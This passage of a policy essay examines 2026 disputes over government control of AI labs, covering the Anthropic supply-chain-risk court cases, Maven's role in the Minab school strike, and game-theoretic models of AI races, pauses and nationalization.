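On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, and government lawyers had since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might have a back door into its models. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the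 company for criticizing it in public. She struck down that designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The second designation rested on a 2018 law with broader wording, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. In April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. That comparison left out the people the disputed uses might harm.

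On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), applies the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the user needs. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. Anthropic cannot reach into a model already in use, but the majority found this irrelevant because the Pentagon will need newer versions and can't rely on one "trapped in amber".

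Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deception and subversion, and that a supplier that openly enforces its published terms is doing neither. Under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic can expect the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and being officially labeled a threat to national security.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects that the court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels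 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are acceptable, and both accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from someone else. So even if Anthropic won completely, it could not stop the government from using another company's model for either purpose.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. American forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

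On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late November, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, lists the causes that Bloomberg's sources gave: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had affected the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military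 was using Maven for work that had once taken human analysts hours. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

None of this shows how much the software was to blame. If the database still listed the site as military, a careful human using the same records might have recommended it too. But with several hours, they might also have looked for a newer photograph. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

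Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His not knowing is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. A lab in that position can't learn from its model's worst mistakes unless the military reports them.

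If Petraeus is right, neither of Anthropic's limits would have saved the children in Minab. The contract ruled out weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but it allowed software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. That approval may not add much protection when the software recommends targets faster than people can check them. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

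The early record does not support the claim, made by supporters of AI targeting, that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate, though better targeting software could do so. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the first American use of Maven in Somalia and found that harm to civilians rose after the software was introduced. This does not prove that the software caused the rise, since commanders may have changed how often they struck, and at what, in the same period.

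### Where the government asked for caution

In other cases the government wanted the labs to be more careful than they had planned. In June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the order rejected any system of licences but invited labs to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, to test in secret. Participation is voluntary, although executives at several labs reportedly believe the government now expects it.

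Early access makes caution possible, but it also gives the government an early look at capabilities it could use itself. An agency that tests a model's ability to break into computers learns how to defend against such attacks and how the model could help it carry them out. The Cairo Review describes the government's new role as both evaluator and early user.

The government soon went further with Fable 5, Anthropic's version of Mythos 5 for the general public. It had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to the model because officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, had reportedly raised the alarm. The government gave no public details or evidence, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

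The Cairo Review suggests that several agencies were involved and that they improvised the decision, because no law specifies who may hold back a model that its developer considers ready. Whether or not officials judged the danger correctly, they were willing to interrupt a leading American lab's business over a harm that had not yet happened. The earlier evidence on disaster spending gave little reason to expect a government to do this.

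| Danger | Who would do the harm | Who would mainly suffer it | What the government wanted from the labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | The American government | Americans | Permission, where lawful |
| Fully autonomous weapons | The American military | People near the fighting, mostly abroad | Permission, where lawful |
| Spying on foreigners and offensive hacking | The American government | Foreigners | Permission, which Anthropic had already given |
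| Hacking with a jailbroken Fable 5 | Criminals or foreign states | People anywhere, including Americans | Restricted access |
| Attacks on widely used cryptography | Foreign states or criminals | People anywhere, including the American military | A pause in research |

The government did not want a limit on surveillance of Americans, as it would have if it were simply protecting Americans and ignoring foreigners. In these five cases, who would do the harm predicts the government's position better than who would suffer it. The government asked for caution when someone else might misuse AI, but asked for permission to use the technology itself.

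The decision rule set out at the start helps explain this. When criminals can misuse a public model, the government bears some of the loss and gets little of the gain, since its own agencies had access to Mythos anyway. When the military is the user, the government gets the whole gain, so it accepts a higher risk. This can happen even if the government cares about its citizens. Officials may also sincerely trust themselves to stay within the law, as people who ask for more power tend to. Still, there are only five cases, all under one president, and the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, which already excludes some kinds of surveillance.

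### Proposals for ownership

The Cairo Review predicts that the state's control over the labs will grow in stages. The government first gets information about new models, then gains a say in who may use them, and then brings the labs into its classified work. It would seize the labs outright only if those stages failed or after a crisis. By this account, soft nationalization is already under way, since the June order belongs to the first stage, the Fable 5 restriction to the second, and secret work on military networks to the third. Some people expected the government to go further, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that it would run its own project to build AGI within a few years.

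A few politicians and writers also want formal ownership, though for different reasons. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose that the government take over both companies if investors abandon them. They would turn the research side into national laboratories supervised by Congress and run the data centres like public water or electricity utilities.

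According to the article, public labs would weigh several harms that private labs neglect. They would take no money from advertisers to promote brands, would train only on properly licensed data, and would use less energy because rival companies would no longer repeat each other's training runs. They would also stop pursuing AGI and concentrate on useful products. Apart from the energy savings, these changes would mostly benefit the American public. The article does not discuss military use, although the Pentagon was the agency most eager to use these models in 2026.

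The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett put safety first in their case, which Khanna (2026) summarizes in *Who should own AI?*. They point out that AI could help someone design a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, and that governments keep control of nuclear technology for similar reasons. They also worry that a few firms could turn economic power into political power, and argue that the public deserves a share of profits that depend on publicly funded research and everyone's data.

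A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning rather than a plan to seize anything now. Of the proposals here, the bill is the most directly tied to a danger the national owner would share with everyone else.

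Other politicians are mainly interested in the money. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. In early June, President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading labs. Officials reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or receiving part of the profits.

### The case against

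Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these ideas, from outright ownership to small stakes, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, and that people find out through competition between firms. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms and methods to support, and would choose for political reasons. He also fears for free speech. He would address the harms of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to every company.

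The Anthropic dispute supports the worry about speech. If Lin's account is right, the government used its power as a customer to punish a company for criticizing it. An owner would have more power over a lab's staff than a customer has. The argument about competition is less convincing for the most dangerous systems, because the competition Thierer values also makes the labs hurry.

Khanna, a columnist at The Straits Times, objects instead that state ownership might make AI safer but would also slow its development and make it less capable, since bureaucracies favour caution over rapid trial and error. Slower development is an advantage for anyone worried about a race, unless a foreign rival keeps going. But Hegseth's January strategy suggests Khanna may be wrong about the caution. In it, Hegseth told one of the world's largest bureaucracies to experiment faster, waive its own rules and treat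 decisions about risk as if the country were at war.

### What a minority stake would change

A government that buys 10% of a lab's shares receives 10% of any dividends and bears 10% of any loss in the lab's market value. If the shares carry ordinary votes, the other shareholders can outvote it on everything, so they can keep the same managers and tell them to take the same risks.

The financial return on the stake would not make the lab more cautious either. If the state owns a share s of the firm in the first example, it gains or loses s × $1 trillion, so s cancels and the threshold stays at the firm's 50%. The threshold falls to the state's 2.5% in that example only if whoever makes the decision also counts the deaths of citizens, which do not appear in a company's accounts.

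In 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but gained little control, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel that year. The share brings no profit but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or transferring jobs abroad. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto training or releasing a dangerous model without giving it a financial interest in going ahead.

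A stake in the profits creates such an interest. A government that owned a tenth of a $2 trillion lab would bear $8 billion of the $80 billion cost of a six-week delay in Gan's main scenario, and one that owned half would bear $40 billion. It would also pay part of every fine it imposed. Konisky and Teodoro found that American regulators fine public facilities less often than private ones, and regulators might treat a company that funds the budget the same way.

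This temptation would be small for a state that fully valued its citizens' lives. If OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth $3.4 trillion, a half stake in each would be worth about $5,200 per American. At $11.8 million per life, that would compensate for only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of death. But budget officials see the dividends every year but not the deaths that a delay prevents.

Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stake is a borderline case of government control. Half the votes would let the government block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and one more vote would let it choose the board. Whether it would then take its citizens' losses into account depends on what it told the board to do, and it could just as easily tell the board to maximize the dividend.

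### From customer to owner

The government's conduct as a customer is good evidence of which uses it would allow as an owner. The users would be the same people with the same military needs, and they have put what they want in writing. If the government owned the lab, there would be no outside supplier who could refuse. A lab employee who objected to a use could resign or complain to a superior, but could not sue the government over the contract, as Anthropic did. The public knows about the emails, the ultimatum and the four-page memo largely because a private company sued.

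Hegseth's strategy is weaker evidence about how fast a national owner would develop new models, because it was about quickly putting models that other people had built into service. A commander who accepts an unreliable tool takes a different risk from a laboratory that trains a system it may not be able to control. The Department of Energy, which has long experience with dangerous research, might also run the project instead of the Pentagon. Congress could forbid particular uses by law, whoever owned the lab, and it could do so now. A law against AI surveillance of Americans would have settled half of the dispute with Anthropic, because "any lawful use" would no longer have included such surveillance.

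The government would probably be less cautious as an owner than it is as a regulator. When officials restricted Fable 5, Anthropic lost the sales and suffered the embarrassment. A government that withdrew its own model would bear both, and would have to admit a mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission was in that position when it ran the nuclear tests in Nevada, and it chose not to test the milk for fallout. On the other hand, officials who ran a lab would know far more about its models than they could learn in 30 days of voluntary access, so they would have a better chance of finding a problem before release.

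Maven may be the best guide to how the government would act as an owner, because it already has most of an owner's powers over the system. Palantir supplies the software, but the Pentagon decides how to use it, when to suspend it and what to tell the public about its mistakes. Hudson points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians. In March, within weeks of the deaths in Minab, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. That decision may have been in preparation before the war, and officials may not yet have known what part the software had played in the deaths. But a suspected jailbreak had been enough to restrict Fable 5, whereas the Pentagon kept using Maven after the deaths.

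## If the United States and China each owned their labs

American officials who wanted AI developed quickly in 2026 often argued that a rival would otherwise get ahead, and the most likely rival is China. If both governments took over their labs, the companies within each country would stop racing each other, but the two national projects could still race. The governments might race harder than companies do because they can fear for their countries' independence, or less hard because they have far more to lose in a catastrophe.

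Neither country owns its leading labs today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind belong to private investors, and so do Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, which build some of the strongest Chinese models.

### How Beijing steers its firms

The Chinese government has considerable control over AI labs without owning them. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. State funds hold 1% "golden shares" in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. City governments have also bought minority stakes in younger labs such as Zhipu. A 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to help with intelligence work, so Beijing could probably get a dangerous model without buying the lab that made it.

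Some of this steering slows the firms down. Washington lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. But Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that few orders had come in, because China was trying to build up its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that wanted AGI before anyone else would tell its labs to buy every chip they could get. China's main AI plan of 2025 also focused mostly on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. Beijing may still be racing, but expect a long race in which it will need its own chips. Even so, this evidence means Washington could easily overestimate how fast China is trying to go, and that estimate can matter as much as the risk itself.

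### What a rival does to the risk threshold

The decision rule at the start gave holding back a value of zero. Now suppose that holding back lets a rival win with probability q, and that the owner counts the rival's victory as a loss R. Holding back is then worth −qR, so the owner goes ahead if (1 − p)B − pL is greater than −qR. Rearranging gives

p < (B + qR) / (B + L)

For the American state in the earlier example, B is $100 trillion and L is $3,900 trillion. If q is 0.5 and R is $400 trillion, the threshold is 300/4,000, or 7.5%, which is three times the risk the state would accept without a rival. That value of R is about $1.2 million per American, and it implies that the state considers a Chinese victory about as bad as losing a tenth of its people.

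The rival's project could also cause the catastrophe. Let r be the probability that it does so if the rival builds it. Holding back then exposes the owner to two losses, L if the rival's project goes wrong and R if it goes well:

p < (B + q[rL + (1 − r)R]) / (B + L)

With r at 10%, the threshold rises to about 11.9%. Even for a state that wouldn't mind a safe Chinese success (R at zero), the threshold is still 7.4% at the same r, because holding back no longer protects the state's citizens from the catastrophe.

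| What the state believes | Risk threshold |
| --- | --- |
| No rival will build the system | 2.5% |
| Going ahead only cuts the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 40% | 3.6% |
| A rival has a 50% chance of building it, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a safe rival victory costs nothing | 7.4% |
| A rival has a 50% chance of winning, safely, at a cost of $400 trillion | 7.5% |
| A rival has a 50% chance of building it, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a safe rival victory costs $400 trillion | 11.9% |
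| A rival has a 50% chance of winning, safely, and that is as bad as the death of every American | 51% |
| A rival will certainly build it and is exactly as likely to cause a catastrophe | Any risk |

Every row except the second is based on the assumption that going ahead stops the rival. If going ahead barely changes the rival's chances, most of the reason to hurry disappears.

The last row is the argument that somebody else will build it anyway. If that is certain, and the other project is just as dangerous, holding back saves nobody. Each government can make this argument about the other, with the other's preparations as its best evidence. Both might then go ahead at a risk that neither would have accepted alone.

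All these figures also assume that the state gives its citizens' lives their full official value. The record on fallout and disaster spending suggests that it often doesn't. A state that gave them a tenth of that value would have a threshold of about 20% without a rival, and about 61% if a rival had a 50% chance of winning and its victory would cost the state $400 trillion. Fear of a rival is therefore most dangerous in a state that already undervalues its own people.

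### Models of the race

The threshold treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but game theorists let both sides respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

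A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

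Replacing several firms with two states lowers the number of competitors, n, but may raise their enmity, e. We can estimate e for each kind of owner from the decision rule, since on this scale e equals (B + R)/(B + L). A firm that would gain $1 trillion by winning, lose $1 trillion in a disaster, and only miss the prize if a rival won has an enmity of 0.5. The state with an R of $400 trillion has an enmity of only 0.125, because a disaster would put so many lives at stake.

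| Who is racing, with μ = 1 | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three firms that would merely miss the prize | 0.5 | 33% |
| Two states that count their citizens' lives in full | 0.125 | 0 |
| Two states that think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster | 1 | 50% |

In this model, nationalization in both countries could remove the danger or make it considerably worse. The two states would do worse than the three firms only if their enmity were above 0.75, meaning that each thought losing the race about as bad as losing three-quarters of its people. A state that gave its citizens' lives a tenth of their official value would exceed that threshold, with an enmity of about 1. Nobody can measure μ, so the percentages are useful for comparing owners but not as forecasts.

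Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either's ability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both, because a team that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead.

Each team in that model chooses once, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states over multiple periods. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits may learn how to deploy safely, but its rival may deploy first.

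A state that is behind waits if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if it is too far behind to win even by cutting corners. If they are very hostile and it has a real chance of winning, it cuts corners. In that case, the risk to both falls if it catches up, because it can then compete without cutting corners. The leader may respond to a rival that cuts corners by deploying early itself, partly to prevent the disaster the rival might cause. The threshold above rose from 7.5% to 11.9% for the same reason.

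Safety research can backfire in this model too. If a powerful version becomes slightly safer, a state that had been content with the weaker version may switch to the powerful one, which raises the total risk. Larger safety improvements reduce the risk.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the basic set-up of Armstrong and colleagues for two states but add luck. The state with the higher score usually wins, and a number called decisiveness sets how often. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 62% of the time if decisiveness is 5 and about 73% if it is 10. Higher decisiveness generally means more risk, because cutting corners on safety does more to improve a state's chance of winning.

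The finding about knowledge changes when luck plays a part. If each state can see how strong the other is, a state that is far behind stops cutting corners to catch up, but two states that are close cut more corners. In the paper's main illustration, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

This matters for ownership because a national project would be much more secret than a company. A company has to sell its models, so anyone can test them, including the Chinese government. If both countries ran classified projects, each government would have to guess how capable the other's models were. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and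 colleagues use the episode to illustrate the danger of secrecy, although one well-chosen case is weak support for their model.

The paper also finds that if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. And if one state is less concerned about a disaster, the other responds by taking less care, even if it is very concerned itself. The paper assumes that autocracies are less concerned than democracies. By that reasoning, an American government that gave full weight to American lives would still take more risks when competing with a careless Chinese project than with a careful one.

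### What happens if only one side slows down

Gan's earlier model of domestic labs had no foreign rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds one, a follower six months behind the leader and running at full speed. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

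If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, and has to do the last stretch mostly by itself. It therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead. (The 12 months is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project. The 81% is how much diffusion it takes to make that assumption come out right.)

In the model, a halt of that length greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some milder slowdowns increase it. The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe if the follower keeps racing.

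| What the leader does | Global probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% |
| Does its research with models that are some months old | 87% |
| Spends 2.5% of its computing power on making models more capable | 57% |
| Spends 5% on that and 25% on safety research | 41% |
| Pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research | 29% |

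The ceiling and the rule about older models both make the leader's own project safer. Ignoring the follower, the ceiling cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But both measures take effect only once the models are very capable, so the follower nearly catches up at the most dangerous stage and adds its own risk to the leader's. A pause at the beginning avoids this problem.

This weakens the earlier case for merging the American labs. Without a foreign rival, a single owner would spend 0.06% of its computing power on capability research, which would cut the risk from 75% to 6%. If it spent that little while the follower raced, it would lose the lead after about 14 months. The lowest risk it can reach with a fixed share for capability research, while staying ahead and keeping safety research at 5%, is the 57% in the table. The merger therefore lowers the risk by 69 percentage points without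 a foreign rival, but by only 23 with one.

Most of these figures also optimistically assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the other project instead continues to the end, the full-speed race has a 99% risk, and the leader's 12-month pause lowers it only to 94%.

### How long an agreement could last

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, though each would still be tempted to cheat. In Gan's model, a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months cuts it to 2.3%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

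Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 0.6 if it keeps its promise while the other cheats. Inspectors may catch a cheat in time for the other country to restart, and both then get 1.0. Inspectors need about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating unattractive, because the cheat's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

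Inspectors have as long to catch a cheat as a secret programme would need to reach the leader's frozen frontier, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later goes faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year, and only 5.7 if it started after two. With less time, inspectors have to look harder to have the same chance of catching it, which costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0, and won't pay more than that for inspections. With Gan's figure for the cost, inspections exceed that limit when the time available falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

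| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never gets started |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never gets started |

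The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because after that the pause would end before a cheat could catch up. The agreement does not necessarily fail at that point.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, under an American–Chinese agreement. By Gan's numbers, such a pause would need either much cheaper monitoring than in the example or a limit on new chips. But the number of months in the example depends heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and says are not based on evidence.

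Gan assumes that each government values control of the technology four times as much as everything else it keeps by surviving, and this choice bears directly on the argument about ownership. If survival instead counts four times as much as control, and the other inputs stay the same, pausing together is worth 3.85 to each country, while cheating successfully is still worth 3.2. Neither would then cheat if it expected the other to pause, even without inspectors. Two owners that gave real weight to their citizens' lives would find a treaty much easier to write, though each would still have to believe that the other did the same.

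### The dispute over a single American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the best-known argument for a national AI project to compete with China. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and thought it should. The argument depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States is only a month or two ahead when AI starts to improve itself quickly, it can't risk stopping for anything. If it is a year or two ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead making sure the systems are safe. On this view, the United States needs to move fast and guard its secrets closely now so that it has time to be cautious later.

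Gan's figures partly support this. A leader with 12 months to spare can use them to cut the risk from 80% to 29%. Guarding secrets helps more than slowing the rival's growth in computing power. Halving the rate at which ideas leak lets the leader pause for about 15 months and lowers the risk to 18%, while halving the growth of the rival's research capacity lowers it to 24%. A project with military-grade security might prevent leaks better than several companies with thousands of staff.

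Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the American lead would grow. Pooling the computing power of all the American companies would speed up the project, but China might pool its own in response, perhaps faster. A single project would be more bureaucratic and would try fewer ideas. It would be harder to steal from but a much more valuable target. China might also blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, to slow the project down.

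Forethought also argues that using the lead to pause would be politically difficult. If the government has justified the project by the need to beat China, it will struggle to explain why the project should stop for six months while China catches up. I find this the most convincing of the objections, because it applies even if everything else in Aschenbrenner's plan works. Forethought concludes that centralization's effect on racing is unclear, but its best guess is that the race would intensify. It thinks centralization is probably bad overall, though mainly because it would concentrate power in whoever runs the project.

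Later critics put more weight on provocation. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the project's supporters expect the winner to gain overwhelming military power. If that is true, the side that is behind has every reason to stop the leader before it finishes, by force if necessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, similarly predicts that states will sabotage any rival that comes close, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. In the decision rule, a project meant to lower q may raise R for the other side, which then accepts more risk.

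So far there is no project to judge. The government has steered the American companies without merging them, and Aschenbrenner's date hasn't passed. The American lead looks shorter than the plan needs. Some estimates from 2026 put Chinese models only about 90 days behind, although a single figure can't describe the gap, which differs for chips, public models and unreleased models. Washington has instead tried to widen the gap by restricting China's access to chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time including overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. According to AsiaOne, Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chipmaking. But China is also trying to make its own chips, which is the sort of response the critics predict a Manhattan Project would provoke, and it started doing so without one.

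### Why two states might find it easier to stop

There is, however, a decent case that national ownership would make it easier to cooperate on catastrophic risks. If an AI system could kill everyone, the United States and China would face the same catastrophe, and neither could push it onto foreigners. There would also be only two owners, and Gan cites work by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking competition law, and they have no inspectors to check that the others comply. States can sign treaties and verify compliance, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear missiles.

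An agreement could also benefit the country that is behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which that country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because a country that cheats loses its benefit. But when the advantage of coming first is large, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

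Inspections are harder. Gan's model includes only their monetary cost, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan also cites, argue that arms control is rare because letting a rival see enough to trust you can also show it how to attack you. That risk would probably be tolerable for a commercial data centre, but it might not be for a national project that trained models for intelligence work and weapons.

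A government doesn't need to own a lab to sign a treaty about it. It can bind private firms by law, and in 2026 three American companies paused their cryptography research after only a request from the NSA. Both governments already have the power over labs in their territory that makes an agreement possible. Ownership would let them carry out a stop order more quickly, but it would also mean that the officials who had to report a violation were running the project that committed it.

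### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi had discussed guardrails for AI earlier in 2026 without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When they met at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*).

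Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and took much the same positions as before. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Xi's position is weak evidence of concern for humanity, because the country that is behind gains most when the one ahead slows down. He would have had reason to ask for restraint whether or not he was worried about a catastrophe, and Trump, whose country was ahead, had reason to refuse.

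The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but then said only that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", a much narrower promise. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement goes further than Biden and Xi's in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

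Neither the channel nor the promise limits how fast anyone develops AI. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American labs had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The 1963 test ban was similarly limited, stopping the tests that both sides could most easily do without. The channel may be more useful than the promise. If the governments used it to report accidents honestly, each would have a better idea of how dangerous the other's work was and less need to assume the worst.

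Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

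## Ownership shared between countries

If the United States and China each owned their labs, the two owners together would be responsible for about 21% of the world's people. Several writers have proposed sharing ownership of a project more widely, among a group of countries or investors from all over the world. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the economic reason in passing, saying that companies do not have to internalize the risks they create, "unlike a national or Allied project". An alliance includes more of the people at risk than a single country, so it ought to be more careful, but whether it would be depends on how the members divide the gains and whose consent the project needs.

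### More members, lower threshold

Suppose again that success is worth $100 trillion, all of which goes to the owners, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. The table shows the results of the decision rule for owners of different sizes, valuing each life at $11.8 million.

| Owner | People | Share of humanity | Gain per person | Risk threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 6 million | 0.07% | $16.7 million | 59% |
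| United States | 330 million | 4% | $303,000 | 2.5% |
| United States and eight close allies | 750 million | 9% | $133,000 | 1.1% |
| United States, the whole EU and other main allies | 1.12 billion | 14% | $89,000 | 0.8% |
| China | 1.4 billion | 17% | $71,000 | 0.6% |
| Every country | 8.2 billion | 100% | $12,000 | 0.1% |

Singapore's threshold is higher than the firm's 50%. Its people would gain more per head than the official value of a life, so a small rich state that captured all the gains could be more reckless than a company, even if it fully valued its citizens' lives. China would be more cautious than the Western alliance only if its government counted all 1.4 billion of its people, and a leader who depends on few supporters has less reason to do so.

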